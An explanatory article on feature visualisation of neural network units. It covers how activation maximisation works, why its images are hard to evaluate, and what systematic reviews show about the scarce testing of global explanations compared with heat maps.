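# Evaluating global explanations of neural networks: why feature visualisation has rarely been tested

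## Global explanations and how feature visualisation works

Feature visualisation is a technique for studying neural networks in which a researcher picks one part of a network and synthesises an image that makes that part respond as strongly as possible. The result is a global explanation, which describes what a network or part of it does across inputs, whereas a local explanation describes why a network gave a particular output for a particular input.

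When an image classifier scores a photograph of a dog on a lawn, a heat map can mark the pixels that mattered most to the "dog" score, perhaps the muzzle and ears and little of the grass. The map holds for that photograph only. Feature visualisation produces a synthetic picture of what raises the "dog" score in general, often a jumble of snouts and fur. It starts from a blank or random image and adjusts it to make the score as high as possible. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) presented both techniques in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* and based both on the gradient of the class score with respect to the pixels. Their heat map takes the gradient once, at the given photograph. Their class image follows the gradient repeatedly from an all-zero image, and they remarked that it "is not specific to any particular image".

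Researchers call the part of a network under study a unit, which may be a single neuron, a channel of a convolutional layer, or a learned direction in a layer. A convolutional layer applies the same small filters at every position of an image, so each channel yields a grid of numbers, and averaging the grid gives one number for the whole image. A unit's activation, a(x), is the number it outputs for an input x. The "dog" score is the activation of a unit that has a label, but most units inside a network have none, which is why people want explanations of them. *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes heat maps and related methods, which address a network's response to an individual sample, from feature visualisations, which address the general sensitivity of a unit.

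*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes an explanation's "plausibility", meaning how convincing it is to people, from its "faithfulness", meaning how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning. The paper gives the example of a text generator that learns from human-written explanations and then supplies reasons for another model's decisions. These reasons will sound sensible but may not match how that model decided. Similarly, a clear image of a spaniel would be a plausible picture of what a "dog" unit responds to, but an unfaithful one if the unit actually responds to collars and leads. A thesis on language models, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), still describes faithfulness as an open validation problem, because nobody can observe a model's decision process directly and the available proxies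 rest on different assumptions.

### Activation maximisation

The search behind feature visualisation is activation maximisation. For any input, one can compute how much the activation would rise or fall if each pixel changed slightly, and that is all the search needs:

1. Fill an image with random noise.
2. Run it through the network and record the unit's activation.
3. Compute the gradient of the activation with respect to the pixels: for every pixel, the rate at which the activation changes as that pixel changes.
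4. Move every pixel a small step in the direction that raises the activation, and return to step 2.

In symbols, x_{t+1} = x_t + ε · ∂a(x_t)/∂x_t, where ε is the step size. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, compare this with ordinary training, which uses the same kind of gradient to adjust the network's weights. Here the weights stay fixed and the image changes. The loop ends after a set number of steps or once the activation has risen far enough. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, used 1,000 steps for every image, while Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, used 2,560.

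A simple example is a unit with two inputs and activation a(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂. Its gradient is (3, 4) everywhere. Doubling x doubles a(x), so the activation can grow without limit unless x is restricted. If x can have a length of at most 1, the activation is largest where x points the same way as the gradient, at (0.6, 0.8), where it equals 3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 = 5. The loop also finds this point. Suppose it starts at (1, 0), where the activation is 3, and each step adds 0.1 times the gradient to x and then shrinks x back to length 1. The activation rises to about 4.04, 4.56 and 4.80 over the first three steps and approaches 5.

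In *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (2009), Erhan, Bengio and colleagues introduced activation maximisation with a limit of this sort, rescaling the image after every step to the average size of the images in their dataset. They also noted that, as in the toy example, the best input of bounded size for a first-layer unit is proportional to the unit's weights, because the unit's total input is a linear function of the pixels. Deeper units are not linear, so the gradient changes from image to image and the search may stop at a local peak.

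Later work mostly replaces the hard limit with a penalty:

x* = argmax [a(x) − λR(x)]

R(x) is a number that grows as the image becomes less like the images one wants, and λ sets how much weight R(x) has relative to the activation. If R(x) = x₁² + x₂² in the toy example, the peak lies at (3, 4)/(2λ). With λ = 2.5 that is (0.6, 0.8) again; with λ = 5 it is (0.3, 0.4), and the activation falls to 2.5. Simonyan and colleagues used this penalty, the squared length of the image. It affects only the size of the answer for a two-input linear unit, but for a real image the choice of R strongly influences what the picture looks like.

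The choice of a(x) also matters. A classifier converts its raw class scores into probabilities that sum to one, so a search that maximises the probability of "dog" can succeed by lowering the other classes' scores. Simonyan and colleagues therefore maximised the raw score, as Zhu and Cangelosi do. However, Nguyen and colleagues point out that maximising the raw score for "hartebeest" is likely to raise the score for "impala" too, because the two antelopes look alike, so the image may not show what is specific to the target unit.

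### Why unconstrained images look like noise, and what makes them legible

Without a penalty, running the loop on a real network usually produces fine speckle that activates the unit very strongly but looks like nothing recognisable. This is partly because the search space is so large. A three-colour image of 224 × 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, and changes too small to see can add up to a large change in activation if they all line up with the gradient. Natural images contain mostly low frequencies, which are broad areas where brightness changes slowly. But the gradient, as Zhu and Cangelosi explain, often has large components in high-frequency directions, where values flip from one pixel to the next, so the search moves in those directions.

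The network's architecture also contributes to the noise. Olah and colleagues traced checkerboard patterns in the gradient to strided convolutions and pooling, which shrink the grid as an image passes through the layers, but said they did not fully understand why the noise forms. It seems closely related to adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly so that a network misclassifies them. If the same search starts from a photograph of a school bus, it can end at an image that still looks like the bus but that the network labels "ostrich".

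The simplest remedies are penalties. The squared-length penalty discourages extreme pixel values. The total variation penalty adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, which reduces speckle, and blurring the image a little at every step has a similar effect. These measures also suppress edges and other fine detail that the unit may respond to. A bilateral filter, which smooths an image while preserving its edges, helps slightly.

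With random transformations, the program shifts, rotates or rescales the image by a small random amount before each step, so that patterns that depend on exact pixel positions lose their effect and more robust ones remain. Olah and colleagues shift the image by up to 16 pixels, scale it by up to 5%, rotate it by up to 5 degrees and then shift it again by up to 8 pixels.

The search can also adjust an image's frequencies instead of its pixels. Any image is a sum of waves of different frequencies, and the Fourier transform gives their coefficients. In a frequency-based parameterisation, the search adjusts these coefficients, z, and an inverse transform F⁻¹ turns them into pixels before each pass through the network. Zhu and Cangelosi use the update z_{i+1} = z_i + η∇a(τ(F⁻¹(z_i))), where τ is the random transformation, η is the step size and the gradient is with respect to z. Olah and colleagues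 also rescaled the frequencies to equal energy and removed the correlations between colours. These changes alter the path the search takes but leave the peaks of a(x) where they are. The pictures were less noisy even without any other constraint, but Olah and colleagues could not tell whether the new path is merely faster or leads to different peaks. A later method, MACO, fixes the magnitudes of the waves at those of natural images and adjusts only their phases.

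Generative models constrain the search most tightly. Nguyen and colleagues describe a 2016 method in which a generator network G turns a code h of 4,096 numbers into a realistic image, and the search runs over codes: h* = argmax [a(G(h)) − λR(h)]. Only images that the generator can produce are candidates. The colours and overall composition become much more natural, but Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that a viewer cannot tell whether a given detail comes from the unit or from the generator. When they trained a classifier on photographs with the colour channels swapped, the visualisations showed the swapped colours, so the generator had not imposed its usual colours. This test is good evidence about colour but provides little evidence about whether a generator adds shapes or whole objects.

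All these remedies amount to assumptions about which images are likely. To make the assumption explicit in the formula, let p(x) be the probability density of natural images and set R(x) = −log p(x). The search then balances activation against likelihood, and the squared-length penalty corresponds to the crude assumption that p is a Gaussian centred on a grey or average image. In *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) look for a distribution of images rather than a single image. They choose the distribution closest to p in Kullback–Leibler divergence among those whose average activation reaches a given level. This distribution is proportional to p(x) · exp(βa(x)), where β grows with the required level. Its most probable image is the x* of the penalised formula with λ = 1/β.

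Zhou and colleagues stress that the two aims conflict. Optimising for high activation tends to produce noise, while staying close to natural images tends to produce generic pictures that don't reflect what the unit responds to. They equate faithfulness with high activation, which is a narrower definition than Jacovi and Goldberg's. A speckled image can activate a unit strongly without showing a viewer anything about how the unit responds to photographs.

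*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) replaces maximisation with distribution matching. It adjusts the image until the distribution of activations in earlier layers matches the one produced by real images that strongly activate the unit. Repeating a motif across the picture is an easy way to raise an activation, but under this objective it only helps if the real images repeat the motif too.

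### From 2009 to 2017

Erhan and colleagues studied small networks trained on handwritten digits of 28 × 28 pixels and on patches of natural images of 12 × 12 pixels. They ran the search from nine random starting points and were surprised that most led to roughly the same pattern. On patches of 20 × 20 pixels, the search no longer converged to a single pattern. They also compared activation maximisation with two other ways of depicting a unit and found its results more interesting to look at, but acknowledged that they had no objective measure for the comparison.

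Simonyan and colleagues applied the method to a classifier trained on 1.2 million photographs. Many of the constraints date from 2015. In *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016) trace Gaussian blur to Yosinski and colleagues, total variation to Mahendran and Vedaldi, and random shifts to Mordvintsev and colleagues, who made their DeepDream pictures by maximising a whole layer at once. Generator networks followed in 2016. In 2017 Olah and colleagues combined random transformations with the Fourier parameterisation and published an image for every channel of GoogLeNet, an image classifier. Google Research's accompanying blog post, *Feature Visualization* (2017), describes a progression through the layers from edges to textures, then patterns, then parts of objects. The technique has since spread beyond classifiers, and *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) adapts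 it to the internal features of diffusion models, which generate images.

### Polysemantic units and sparse autoencoder features

When Olah and colleagues searched for several dissimilar images that strongly activate one GoogLeNet neuron, they got cats, foxes and cars. A neuron that responds strongly to several unrelated things is called polysemantic, and a single synthetic image may show only one of those things or a blend of them. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over several neurons, so that each neuron helps represent several concepts.

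Sparse autoencoders are meant to undo this packing. A sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary network that takes the vector z of a layer's activations, computes a list of numbers f₁, …, f_m, most of them zero, and rebuilds z as approximately f₁d₁ + … + f_m d_m. It is trained to reconstruct z accurately from few non-zero numbers. Each d_i is a direction in the layer's activations, called a sparse autoencoder feature, and f_i is its activation. Researchers hope that each feature stands for one concept. Zhou and colleagues claim only that the features can reduce polysemanticity and are often easier to interpret.

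Activation maximisation works on a feature as it does on any other unit, with a(x) = f_i(x). *Resolving superposition in AI for interpretability and cross-modal alignment in patient-neuronal images* (2026) applies the method this way to synthesise 128 × 128 pixel images, with penalties on the Fourier coefficients and on pixel brightness, each with λ = 0.0001.

### Other global explanations

The oldest alternative is to search a dataset for natural exemplars, the real images that activate a unit most. These always look natural, but a photograph of a bird on a branch doesn't show whether the unit responds to the bird or the branch. Nguyen and colleagues warn that when several things activate a unit, the nine top-activating images usually shown may all contain the same one.

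*Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) lists several systems that write textual descriptions of neurons: MILAN, which uses a trained image-to-text model; DnD, which uses multimodal models; and MAIA, an agent that runs its own experiments on a neuron.

With concept vectors, a person chooses a concept and the method finds the corresponding direction in a layer's activations. Fel, Hervier and colleagues (2022) recommend concept vectors in *Xplique*, arguing that feature visualisation leaves all the interpreting to the user. Their software library offers both methods, along with heat maps. *Probing the Probes* (2025) combines the two methods by running activation maximisation on concept vectors, and finds that some vectors for "boat" produce images with more water than others.

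A surrogate model is a simpler model, such as a small decision tree, that imitates the network's outputs closely enough for people to study it instead. *What is Missing?* (2026) extends a similar idea to explanations in general and treats each as a simplified causal model of the network. On this account, feature visualisation keeps a single causal path, from the image to the chosen unit, and produces the one input that maximises that unit's activation.

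## What the literature shows about the gap

Researchers have been slower to test global explanations than local ones, as three groups pointed out between 2020 and 2024. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) wrote in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* that earlier quantitative evaluations had covered only explanations of a network's final decisions, whereas their own experiment dealt with units inside the network. Geirhos and colleagues (2023) wrote that feature visualisation lacked good sanity checks, which are tests that every sound method must pass but that an unsound method may pass too. In *CoSy*, Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024) contrasted the considerable effort put into evaluating local explanations with a "relatively limited focus on evaluating global methods".

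Kopf and colleagues are mainly concerned with methods that describe neurons in words. They compare six of these, which optimise five different quantities between them. The developers also tested their descriptions in different ways. Some compared them with the class labels of output neurons, one team asked crowd workers to pick the best description, and another measured agreement with descriptions written by people. Scores from different papers therefore can't be compared. Kopf and colleagues object that activation maximisation does not scale, because somebody has to inspect every image by hand.

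All three groups were presenting their own tests, so they had some reason to stress how little testing had been done before. Systematic reviews are a more independent check, because reviewers follow stated search rules and count what they find.

### Papers from 2014 to 2020

Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, reviewed how researchers evaluate explanations of machine learning models. In May 2021 they searched a computer science bibliography for papers from twelve major conferences, published between 2014 and 2020, whose titles contained a word beginning with "explain", "explanat" or "interpret". They found 606 papers and kept 361 after removing workshop papers, tutorials and papers on other subjects. Of these, 312 introduced a new explanation method and 49 only applied or evaluated existing ones.

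Global explanations are fairly common in this collection. Of the 312 papers that introduce a new method, 64% explain single predictions (local explanations) and 30% explain some general property of a model (global explanations). Of the 49 papers that reuse and test existing methods, 82% explain single predictions. The difference amounts to only about nine of the 49 papers, so it is weak evidence at best. Nauta and colleagues suggest that local explanations may be easier to apply and compare.

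The 30% also includes much besides feature visualisation, such as scores for how important each input feature is across a whole dataset. The search probably also missed work on feature visualisation, because titles like *Feature Visualization* and *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* contain none of the three search terms. Nauta and colleagues acknowledge that they left out papers whose titles name only a specific kind of explanation, because they preferred to keep irrelevant papers out of the sample even if that made it less complete.

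A third of the 312 papers offered only anecdotal evidence, meaning a few examples that look convincing. A quantitative evaluation appeared in 58% and a user study in 22%, and the share with user studies stayed at around 20% over time. These figures combine local and global methods. Evaluation was more common than in earlier surveys, one of which found any evaluation beyond toy examples in only 21% of 190 studies, although the choice of conferences may explain part of the difference.

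Anecdotal evidence is weak because a viewer sees the combined result of the network and the explanation method. If the picture looks wrong, the network may have learned something odd or the method may have misrepresented it. Nauta and colleagues give the example of a classifier that tells huskies from wolves by the snow in the background. A heat map that highlights the snow correctly shows what the classifier relies on, even though it looks like a mistake and would score badly against an outline of the animal. Likewise, if a "dog" unit responds to collars and leads, a faithful image of what it detects would look like a mistake.

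Nauta and colleagues also sorted the quantitative evaluations that need no human participants into 29 methods, and listed the types of explanation that researchers had mainly evaluated with each. One type, "representation synthesis", covers artificially produced images that explain what a model represents, including activation maximisation and feature visualisation. It appears under seven of the 29 methods. The right-hand column below shows how each method's definition applies to an image that activation maximisation produced from noise.

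| Method | What it measures | What it could show about a feature visualisation |
|---|---|---|
| Connectedness | Whether a counterfactual (an altered input that gets a different prediction) lies close to the training data | How ordinary the image is |
| Counterfactual compactness | How much of an input has to change before the prediction changes | Nothing, since there is no original input |
| Pragmatism | How hard it would be for a person to make the suggested change | Nothing, for the same reason |
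| Size | How large or how sparse the explanation is | Little, since all the images have the same number of pixels |
| Perceptual realism | How closely generated images resemble real ones | How natural the image looks |
| Covariate homogeneity | How consistently one element of the explanation stands for one human concept | Whether the unit has a single recognisable meaning |
| Target discriminativeness | Whether another model can tell the correct class from the explanation | Whether the image shows the right class, if the unit has a label |

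Three of the seven are specific to counterfactuals, so at most four apply to feature visualisation. Perceptual realism is usually measured with the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares how similar a set of generated images is to a set of real ones. It does not test whether the images show what a unit responds to. A generator that produced a realistic photograph of a spaniel for every unit in a network could still score well if its pictures were varied enough. Target discriminativeness comes closest to testing whether an image is faithful, but it depends on recovering a label from the image, and most units inside a network have no label.

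Nauta and colleagues call faithfulness "correctness", and they list synthesised images under none of their six methods for measuring it. Two of the methods delete features from an input and measure how the output changes, which is impossible when the explanation belongs to no input. Others could in principle be used on feature visualisation. One applies the explanation method to a simple model whose workings are already known, and another trains a network on artificial data in which only one feature, such as the colour of a flower, separates the classes. Feature visualisation is missing from the list because the list reflects what researchers had done by 2020.

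None of the 29 methods measures how strongly a synthesised image activates its unit either, which Zhou and colleagues equate with faithfulness. The closest is the preservation check, but it again requires an original input, because the researcher feeds the explanation back into the model and sees whether the model makes the same decision as it did for that input.

Nauta and colleagues list 24 papers that used forward simulatability in studies with people. Participants see an explanation, sometimes with the input, and try to guess the model's prediction. Borowski and colleagues adapted this kind of test to units inside a network. Nauta and colleagues describe forward simulatability only in terms of a model's predictions, which fits Borowski and colleagues' account of the earlier literature.

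### Metrics up to January 2025

Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2026) cover more recent work in *Unifying VXAI*. The review was published in January 2026, but its last database search was on 15 January 2025. They searched three databases, mainly for earlier surveys, and followed the references back to the papers that introduced each metric. They kept 362 of 1,459 papers and merged the more than 400 metrics in them into 41 groups. They excluded evaluations with human participants, so their count omits experiments on feature visualisation like that of Borowski and colleagues.

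The review does not separate metrics for local explanations from metrics for global ones. Dembinsky and colleagues argue that most metrics can serve for both, since averaging local scores over many explanations gives a global result. This is reasonable for heat maps, but a feature visualisation provides no scores for single inputs that could be averaged.

They sort the 41 groups by type of explanation. For each type, they distinguish groups that researchers have already used from those that seem adaptable but have no published use.

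| Type of explanation | Groups with published use | Groups including adaptable ones |
|---|---|---|
| Feature attributions, such as heat maps | 25 | 25 |
| Examples, such as counterfactuals and prototypes | 15 | 25 |
| Surrogate models | 11 | 21 |
| Concepts | 6 | 22 |
| Natural-language explanations | 2 | 17 |

A group can appear in several rows, so the columns do not add up to 41. The table supports the claim of neglect fairly well, although the types do not correspond exactly to local and global explanations. Attributions are mostly local and have by far the most metrics in use. Surrogates may imitate a whole model or only its behaviour near one input. Dembinsky and colleagues place concepts halfway between local and global, because detecting a concept in one image is local, while the concept's overall contribution to the model is global. Natural-language explanations include reasons for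 a single prediction and descriptions that another language model writes afterwards.

The table has no row for synthesised images. The closest type is examples, which Dembinsky and colleagues define as explanations that are themselves possible inputs. A feature visualisation fits that definition, but the examples they discuss are counterfactuals, prototypes and influential or representative samples. Ten of the metric groups for this type concern plausibility, so even if feature visualisation counts as an example explanation, many of the metrics that would then apply to it test whether the result looks reasonable.

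The review is also relevant to what Geirhos and colleagues wrote about sanity checks. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues introduced two well-known checks for heat maps. In the first, the researcher replaces a network's trained weights with random ones and computes the heat map again. If the map hardly changes, it can't depend on what the network learned. In the second, the researcher trains a network on randomly shuffled labels and compares its heat maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels. Adebayo and colleagues showed that some convincing heat maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, which outlines shapes without using the network.

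Dembinsky and colleagues found seven papers that introduced versions of these checks, five for random weights and two for shuffled labels. They record published use only for attributions, but mark both checks as adaptable to the other four types. This agrees with Geirhos and colleagues, although the review included only papers that proposed metrics, so it may have missed a study that applied an existing check to feature visualisations.

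Earlier reviews had much the same focus. Dembinsky and colleagues list 30 of them, from 2019 to 2025. Five deal only with feature attributions, two only with counterfactuals and one only with rules. None is devoted to synthesised images.

The evaluation of attributions has problems too. Few of the 41 groups have a threshold for a good score, and Dembinsky and colleagues found no consensus on which metric to use when. The most common approach, with 119 papers, compares an explanation with a known or annotated answer. Where people supplied the annotations, the comparison tends to measure plausibility, because the network may not reason as the annotators do. Local explanations are ahead in that researchers have many imperfect metrics for them and have begun to compare those metrics.

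### Evaluation software

Researchers are more likely to run a test that already exists as software. Le, Nauta and colleagues surveyed the available toolkits in *Benchmarking eXplainable AI* (2023). They searched GitHub on 1 December 2022, added results from a general web search and a conference programme, and kept 17 toolkits that contained at least one metric for evaluating explanations. Twelve were solely for evaluation, and five mainly generated explanations.

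The 17 toolkits implement 86 metrics, which cover only five of the 13 types of explanation in Nauta and colleagues' scheme: feature importance, heat maps, localisation (marking the relevant region of an input), prototypes, and decision trees or rules. Thirteen of the toolkits cover only feature importance, heat maps or both. None of the 17 has a metric for synthesised images.

Quantus, examined in version 0.3.1, supports all five types, the widest range. Dembinsky and colleagues count 27 metrics in its developers' 2023 paper and classify the toolkit as limited to feature attributions. By either account, Quantus has no metrics for feature visualisation.

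The same is true of OpenXAI, for which Le and colleagues list 11 metrics. Six measure how far an attribution agrees with a known answer or with another attribution method. Two alter features of the input and record how the prediction changes, and three measure how stable the attribution is when the input changes slightly. All 11 need an importance score for each feature of a particular input, so a developer could not extend them to feature visualisation with a small code change.

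Xplique, the library by Fel and colleagues that produces both heat maps and feature visualisations, is not among the 17. The survey also describes toolkits as they were at the end of 2022, and they change quickly. Le and colleagues found that even attribution results were not comparable across toolkits, so a researcher who reports a score has to name both the metric and the software used.

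## Why an explanation without an input is hard to score

A feature visualisation is not tied to any particular input, so a researcher who wants to test one must first decide what to change, what to measure and what result would count against it.

### What a deletion test needs

In a made-up example, a classifier gives a photograph a "dog" probability of 0.90, and a heat map ranks the photograph's pixels by importance. When a researcher paints the top-ranked 15% of the pixels grey, the probability falls to 0.30. Painting the same number of random pixels grey lowers it only to 0.85. The difference is evidence that the heat map marks pixels the network relied on. If the two drops had been equal, the ranking would have been no better than chance.

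Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain*, describe the standard version of this test, Deletion, which removes pixels step by step and averages the outputs:

Del = (1/L) · Σ m(x_k), for k = 1 to L

Here x_k is the image without its k top-ranked pixels, m is the network's output for the class, and L is the largest number of pixels removed. A low score is good because it means the output fell early. If removing the top-ranked 5%, 10% and 15% of the pixels lowers the "dog" probability to 0.70, 0.45 and 0.30, the average is 0.48. Removing random pixels instead might lower it to 0.89, 0.87 and 0.85, an average of 0.87. Gevaert and colleagues stop at 15% because a heavily masked image no longer resembles anything in the network's training data. A companion test, Insertion, starts from a blank image and puts the top-ranked pixels back,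 so a high score is good.

A feature visualisation of the same "dog" unit is a jumble of snouts and fur, with no photograph to remove pixels from and no 0.90 to compare with. The researcher could grey out patches of the synthetic image, and the activation would fall, but that would only show which patches matter to the unit's response to that image. She could also collect photographs and see whether the unit responds to those that resemble the visualisation, but somebody would have to judge which ones resemble it.

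A heat map predicts that removing some pixels will lower the score more than removing others, but a feature visualisation predicts nothing until somebody adds a rule for deriving expected activations from the picture. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) breaks tests of local explanations down into three choices: how to read the explanation as a claim about the model, which comparisons bear on that claim, and how to combine the results. In a deletion test, the claim is the heat map's ranking of pixels, the comparisons are between a photograph and masked copies of it, and the results are averaged. The paper discusses only local explanations, but anyone who tests a feature visualisation faces the same choices with much less information to guide them.

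### Three ways to read one picture

*Feature Visualization* calls "What do we want examples of?" the core question in working with examples. A synthetic image could represent the input that activates a unit most, the inputs that typically activate it in practice, or everything that activates it. Activation maximisation searches only for the first or, with a penalty, for a compromise between maximum activation and legibility. People who look at the result usually want to know what activates the unit in practice.

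The peak and the typical cause can look nothing alike. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, retell an example from Huszár about a unit that responds to Gaussian noise, which looks like the static on an untuned television. The image that maximises its activation may be a plain grey square. One way this can happen is if the activation is the log of the image's probability density under the noise distribution. When each of the d pixel values has mean 0 (mid-grey) and variance 1, this gives

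a(x) = −½‖x‖² + constant

which is largest at x = 0, a uniform grey. But a sample of noise has a length close to √d. For a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, d is 150,528 and the length is about 388, give or take 1, so noise practically never comes near the grey square. The square is correct as a picture of the peak and badly wrong as a picture of the typical cause, and nobody can mark it right or wrong without knowing which of the two it is supposed to show.

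No single image is likely to show everything that activates a unit. Olah and colleagues acknowledge that optimisation generally yields one extreme example, whereas a search through a dataset can show what activates a unit weakly, moderately and strongly. Borowski and colleagues mention the worry that a pattern producing 70% of the maximal activation would never appear in the optimised image. Geirhos and colleagues have proved that a unit's maximum does not determine how it responds to other inputs without much prior knowledge of the network.

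### Activation as a score

A unit's activation is a poor score for a synthetic image because the search that produced the image has already maximised it, even though measuring it requires no observer or label. Suppose that speckle from an unconstrained search reaches an activation of 60, a legible picture of fur reaches 25, and the best photograph in the dataset reaches 10 (again fictitious figures). Ranked by activation, the speckle would be the best explanation and the photograph the worst, although the speckle is useless to a viewer. Geirhos and colleagues report that in real networks, too, feature visualisations usually activate units far more than natural images do.

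Subtracting a penalty for unnatural images doesn't solve the problem, because the choice of penalty can determine which image scores higher. The score becomes a(x) − λR(x), which is what the improved search maximises. If R is 10 for the speckle and 1 for the fur, the speckle scores 50 and the fur 24 when λ is 1, but the speckle scores 10 and the fur 20 when λ is 5. Activation is still useful as a minimum requirement, since an image that barely activates a unit is a poor picture of what activates it most. But high activation doesn't show that a viewer who studies the image will learn anything true about the unit.

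### Hidden units have no answer key

For a classifier's output units, a researcher can at least compare an explanation with the class label. Kopf and colleagues point out that this kind of check is limited to output units. (Even there, the label gives what the unit should respond to, which may differ from what it does respond to.)

Unit 143 in one of GoogLeNet's middle layers illustrates the problem. An ordinary visualisation of it shows eyes and downward-curving edges, and Olah and colleagues remark that a viewer might think the unit detects the tops of dogs' heads. They then generated several images at once, adding a term to the objective that pushed the images to differ. Some had no eyes, and one had edges that curved upwards. This suggested that the unit responds mostly to fur texture. Photographs that activate it were broadly consistent with this, including one of a spoon with a colour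 and texture similar to dog fur.

This investigation was sensible and corrected a mistaken reading, but Olah and colleagues had no known right answer to check their conclusion against. "Fur texture" fits the images they looked at, but "short parallel strokes in brown" might fit them too. To score the original picture, someone would first have to establish what the unit detects, which is the question the picture was meant to answer.

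### The choice of test images

The result of any test with photographs depends on which photographs the researcher picks. Suppose a viewer has seen only the ordinary picture of unit 143 and believes the unit detects dogs' heads. If she has to say whether a spaniel or a lorry activates the unit more, she will answer correctly, though for the wrong reason. If she has to choose between the furry-looking spoon and a smooth-haired dog's face, she may well get it wrong. Both tests are fair, but the picture would look excellent on the first and misleading on the second.

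Borowski and colleagues took their test photographs from the extremes of each unit's activation range to give participants the best chance of success. They acknowledge that the results may not hold for photographs with less extreme activations. Kopf and colleagues have a similar objection to descriptions based on the images that activate a unit most, which show only the far end of the distribution and may not represent the unit's overall behaviour. Random selection would not be neutral either, because most of the photographs would activate the unit weakly and the test would provide little evidence about the strong responses that the picture is about.

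### Units that respond to several things

It is unclear what a correct picture of a polysemantic unit would be. For example, if the synthetic image for the GoogLeNet neuron that responds to cats, foxes and cars shows only a cat's face, it will pass a test with photographs of cats and fail one with photographs of cars. A scorer could give the image full marks because what it shows is accurate, or a third because it leaves out foxes and cars.

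Generating several different images helps, but somebody has to decide how many. Olah and colleagues also warn that pushing the images to differ can introduce unrelated features, such as eyes. An extra image might therefore show something else the unit detects, or only a feature introduced to make the images differ.

### Readers and tasks

A score for a picture's usefulness depends on who looks at it and what they are trying to do. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, showed that the task matters for explanations of single predictions. They asked 320 lay people to judge whether the same classifier had labelled images correctly in two tasks. On images of everyday objects and animals, people who also saw three similar training photographs judged correctly 76.1% of the time, against 72.6% for people who saw a heat map. On dog breeds, the similar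 photographs made people less accurate, with 57.2% of judgements correct, against 61.7% for people who saw only the classifier's confidence.

Expertise may matter less than expected when people use feature visualisations to predict activations. Borowski and colleagues found no significant difference between experts and lay people, although a moderate difference could easily go undetected with 23 participants. Participants also gave widely varying ratings of how intuitive the pictures were. Researchers therefore need several people per picture, and the amount of human testing becomes an obstacle for networks with thousands of units.

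### Which units appear in print

A published set of feature visualisations may favour the units that came out well. Olah and colleagues say they illustrated random directions that they had hand-picked for interpretability, though they also published an image for every channel of the network. Ten striking pictures from a network of several thousand units show that the method can produce a striking picture, but not how often it does.

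Borowski and colleagues tested this worry by comparing units that looked especially interpretable with units chosen at random. Participants did slightly better on the hand-picked units, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the researchers concluded that the issue is minor. This is somewhat reassuring, but only ten people took part in this experiment, the comparison covered one network, and the hand-picked units all came from one type of branch within it.

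### Habits of the field

The difficulties described so far would slow down a researcher who wanted to test feature visualisations, but several critics argue that many researchers were not particularly trying to test them.

Leavitt and Morcos make the broadest case, arguing that interpretability research relies too much on intuition and that researchers seldom state hypotheses that an experiment could refute. They name 14 works on single units that make claims based solely on visualisation or qualitative properties, including the papers by Erhan, Simonyan and Olah and their colleagues. The claim that some image strongly activates a unit is technically falsifiable but weak, because a unit that does nothing important will also have such an image.

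They illustrate this by improving a bad hypothesis in stages. "Feature-selective neurons are the foundation" of how a network functions is too vague to test. "We should find feature-selective neurons" is testable, but finding some proves little. A stronger version is that if selectivity in single neurons is necessary for accuracy, then switching off neurons selective for curves should lower accuracy on round objects, in proportion to how selective the neurons are. The strongest version adds a rival hypothesis, that the network relies on combinations of neurons, and specifies which result would favour it. For unit 143, the prediction would be that switching the unit off makes the network worse at recognising furry animals but not lorries. This experiment would test an interpretation of a picture without scoring the picture itself.

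Leavitt and Morcos also blame the appeal of the images. A vivid picture can give viewers a strong feeling of understanding whether or not it is faithful, and they advise researchers to "question their 'wow'". They may well be right, but the appeal of images can't explain why researchers tested local explanations more. Heat maps are persuasive pictures too, and Leavitt and Morcos use them as their other main example of misleading intuition, yet people have developed dozens of metrics for them.

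Another reason is that many researchers regard feature visualisation as a tool for exploring a network. A post also titled *Feature Visualization*, by the project Explainable Intelligent Systems, draws an analogy with psychology, where researchers distinguish exploratory analyses, which generate hypotheses, from confirmatory ones, which test hypotheses with a procedure fixed in advance. Researchers working on feature visualisation do not customarily fix the procedure in advance. They adjust the search, look at the pictures, and keep the adjustments that make the pictures more intelligible. The post concludes that such pictures cannot confirm that a network's units have intelligible functions, because the procedure favours intelligible pictures from the start. It still defends the practice as a necessary first step when clear hypotheses are hard to find.

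On that view, it is acceptable to leave a picture untested as long as nobody treats it as a finding. Leavitt and Morcos agree that a method may supply an intuition for other methods to test, but problems arise when nobody runs those tests.

Researchers probably also faced less outside pressure to test global explanations. Shanklin and colleagues discuss American lenders, who must by law tell a rejected applicant the principal reasons for the decision. Lenders who use machine learning models therefore need accurate explanations of single decisions. No comparable rule requires anyone to explain what an individual unit in a network detects. Such demands plausibly drew effort towards local explanations, but this is conjecture.

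Published papers document that researchers tune pictures for legibility, rely on visual inspection and hand-pick examples. The difficulties of scoring are also well documented, since several have caused trouble in experiments. The claim that any of this caused the shortage of tests is an inference, because Leavitt and Morcos and the Explainable Intelligent Systems post base their arguments on methods and published papers, not on surveys of researchers' reasons.

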